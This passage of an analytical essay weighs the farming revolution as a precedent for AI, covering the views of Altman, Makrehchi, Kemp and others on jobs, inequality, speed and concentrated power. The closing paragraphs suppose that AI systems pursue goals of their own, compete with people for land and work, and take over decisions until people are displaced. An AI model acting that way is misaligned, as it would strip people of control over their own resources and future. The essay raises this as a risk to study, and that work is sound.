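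Altman returned to the farmer in October 2025. According to ArnoldIT's *OpenAI Explains the Valueless Job* (2025), he said the thought made him "a little less worried" but "more worried in some other ways", and that farming is real work because it keeps people alive. Futurism's *Altman Reality* mocked the idea that workers should stop worrying because an imaginary farmer would look down on their jobs anyway. A more serious problem is that the comparison, which concerns whether work feels meaningful, doesn't show that anyone will pay for the new work or how long people will wait for it.

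Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and Fortune (2026) reports him saying that the next few years will be "a painful adjustment". He and the LessWrong author both expect a difficult period that could lead to a much better world, but they differ over how bad that period will be and whether it is worth it to the people who live through it.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the computer engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) makes the reassuring argument that societies eventually learned to govern every past upheaval. His list of upheavals runs from writing, about 3200 BCE, to the internet, and leaves out farming. Including farming would weaken his argument, because the first farmers had no institutions that could govern such a change, and the states that later managed farming societies also taxed and conscripted them. He does include the Columbian Exchange, which he says states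 and markets absorbed. But it brought diseases that killed a large part of the native population of the Americas, so "absorbed" fits the surviving institutions better than it fits the people affected.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the farming revolution only as a benchmark for how much AI could change society. They propose three levels of transformative AI. At the lowest level, AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. At the middle level, it would change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the farming or industrial revolution by drastically changing measures of human progress and well-being.

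Farming is an awkward example of the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit industry in particular with the sharp change in well-being, and their chart of economic output and war-making capacity starts in 2000 BCE, long after farming began. Farming clearly qualifies for its effect on population and may also qualify for its effect on health, though it made health worse. Their definition allows for this because it doesn't specify a direction, but a reader could easily take a comparison with farming as a promise of improvement.

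### Whether the reading follows the view of AI

Five of these seven uses of history involve a judgment about whether ordinary people gained.

| Source | Emphasises | Gives little weight to | Expects from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* | Poor health until industry | Places where height held up | Probably a harmful period, even if all ends well |
| Irish Examiner | Diamond's account, and the difficulty of going back | The slow start, when going back was easier | Lost jobs and autonomy unless the public intervenes |
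| Kemp | Grain that rulers could seize | Canals and protection that rulers may have provided | Catastrophe or less freedom, unless people share out power |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | Gains that went to elites | Gains that went into population | Wider inequality unless workers have more power |
| Altman | Modern wealth as a farmer would see it | Foragers, and the generations in between | Painful years, then abundance |
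| Makrehchi | Upheavals since writing | Farming | Mostly manageable change, with a small risk of disaster |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | The size of the change | Whether people gained | Several possible levels of change |

In the first five rows, the reading of history matches the outlook on AI. If each match were a coin toss, all five would match about 3% of the time, but the rows are not a random sample. People who write to persuade choose examples that help their case, and people who see no connection between farming and AI don't write about it.

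The LessWrong author's own account is the clearest evidence that a view of AI can come before the historical evidence used to support it. The author admits to reaching the conclusion first, and then asked ChatGPT about the near-term effects of five great technologies. When the answer listed only benefits, the author asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most people at first. ChatGPT supplied one, and it probably would have argued the opposite if asked.

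The influence may also run the other way. Kemp said on the podcast The Great Simplification that most of his colleagues had some story about history in mind when they thought about the future. For some, the story was that technology drives progress and is largely beyond our control. He wrote the book partly to test such stories against the evidence, though he was already studying catastrophes for a living. The host, Nate Hagens, said Kemp's argument was the podcast's whole premise in different words.

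Several people hold a view of history that doesn't fit their view of AI. According to the LessWrong post, the philosopher Toby Ord, best known for his work on human extinction, assumes that long-term progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous. He worries that technology could still end humanity. Ben Garfinkel, who has worked with Dafoe on the risks of competition, found little support in ancient population data for the accelerating growth that would make explosive AI more plausible. Altman's allies don't all agree with him either. In Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a writer who favours rapid growth calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and asks whether his timeline is too optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI, makes a similar complaint more harshly in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

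A writer who changed their mind about farming and then about AI, or the reverse, would be much better evidence that the two views are linked, but none of these works describes such a change. Researchers could test the link by showing the skeletal evidence to some participants, chosen at random, and then asking all of them about farming and AI. If the evidence changed opinions about farming but not about AI, that would suggest the analogy has little effect on what people think about AI.

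### Where the comparison breaks down

Early farmers' gains went largely into having more children, whereas gains from AI may go into building more machines. Altman expects robots that can mine minerals, run factories and build more robots, and thinks the cost of machine intelligence will fall to nearly the cost of electricity. If AI's gains do go into machines, population growth would not keep people poor as it did early farmers, which makes the precedent less worrying for average income.

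The loss of the Malthusian mechanism makes the farming precedent more worrying for people who live by wages. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. If an hour of office work took 1,000 such queries, the electricity would cost about 3 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, although chips would add to that. Machines don't need food, so competition with them could push the wage for the same work far below what a person can live on, and a fall in population would not raise it again. Without the mechanism, AI also lacks one of the best defences of farming, that it allowed many more people to live. Hanson's copied minds could restore that defence, but only if they have experiences that matter morally.

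The second difference is speed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will begin improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. A short transition would affect far fewer generations than farming did, and people who remembered life before AI would still be alive to demand parts of it back. That makes the precedent less worrying, but by less than the dates suggest, because far more people are alive today. If the world's population grew at a steady rate from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 200 million in year 1, people lived about 500 billion years of life in that period. One bad year for today's 8 billion people would last a ten-thousandth as long but include about a sixtieth as many years of life.

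A faster transition may also do more harm to the people living through it, as it seems to have done to early farmers' health, judging by their skeletons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly warn that if AI spreads much faster than electricity did, employers may struggle to find new uses for displaced workers.

People can also foresee some of the effects of AI and argue about them, which the first farmers could not do, so the precedent is less worrying. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that farming fitted the post's thesis best because nobody had planned it, and that people have sometimes anticipated the effects of later technologies. But foresight helps only if people act on it. Kemp points out that makers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, knew in the 1970s that the chemicals might cause cancer, and that fossil fuel companies lobbied to make people doubt climate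 science. In both cases, the people who knew most had reasons to keep quiet. Citizens' juries are meant to deal with this, since a randomly chosen nurse has less to lose from stopping a profitable product than the people who make it.

If the main danger is a race, the farming precedent is less worrying for AI, because the few leading developers can negotiate limits more easily than farming households could. Kemp adds that in experiments on sharing a common resource, people usually avoid ruining it once they can talk to each other. But he thinks large organisations behave worse than individuals, and that rivals often cooperate at everyone else's expense, as competing oil companies did when they lobbied together.

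Anyone with seed and land could begin to farm, but very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. This makes the precedent more worrying if the main danger is concentrated power. Luke Drago, who co-wrote The Intelligence Curse, recommends open-source AI as a remedy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. However, if many more groups had powerful models, an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach and enforce. Measures against concentration can therefore make a race harder to prevent, and vice versa.

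The last and most worrying difference is that AI systems might compete with people for work or land, which wheat never did with farmers. In Drago's scenario, AI replaces people as economic actors while a few people control it. If AI systems pursued goals of their own, nobody might be in control, and people would be more like Europe's foragers than its farmers. The LessWrong author raises this possibility by asking whether the right precedent is a technological revolution or the emergence of a smarter species.

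Europe's foragers lasted longest where farmers had little use for their land, as in the Rhine and Meuse wetlands. The danger from competing AI systems would similarly depend on how much they need the same resources as people. Data centres already need land and electricity, although people still own both and decide who gets them. If AI systems took over those decisions and displaced people entirely, even those who see farming as progress could take no comfort from the comparison, because there would be no later generations of people to benefit.
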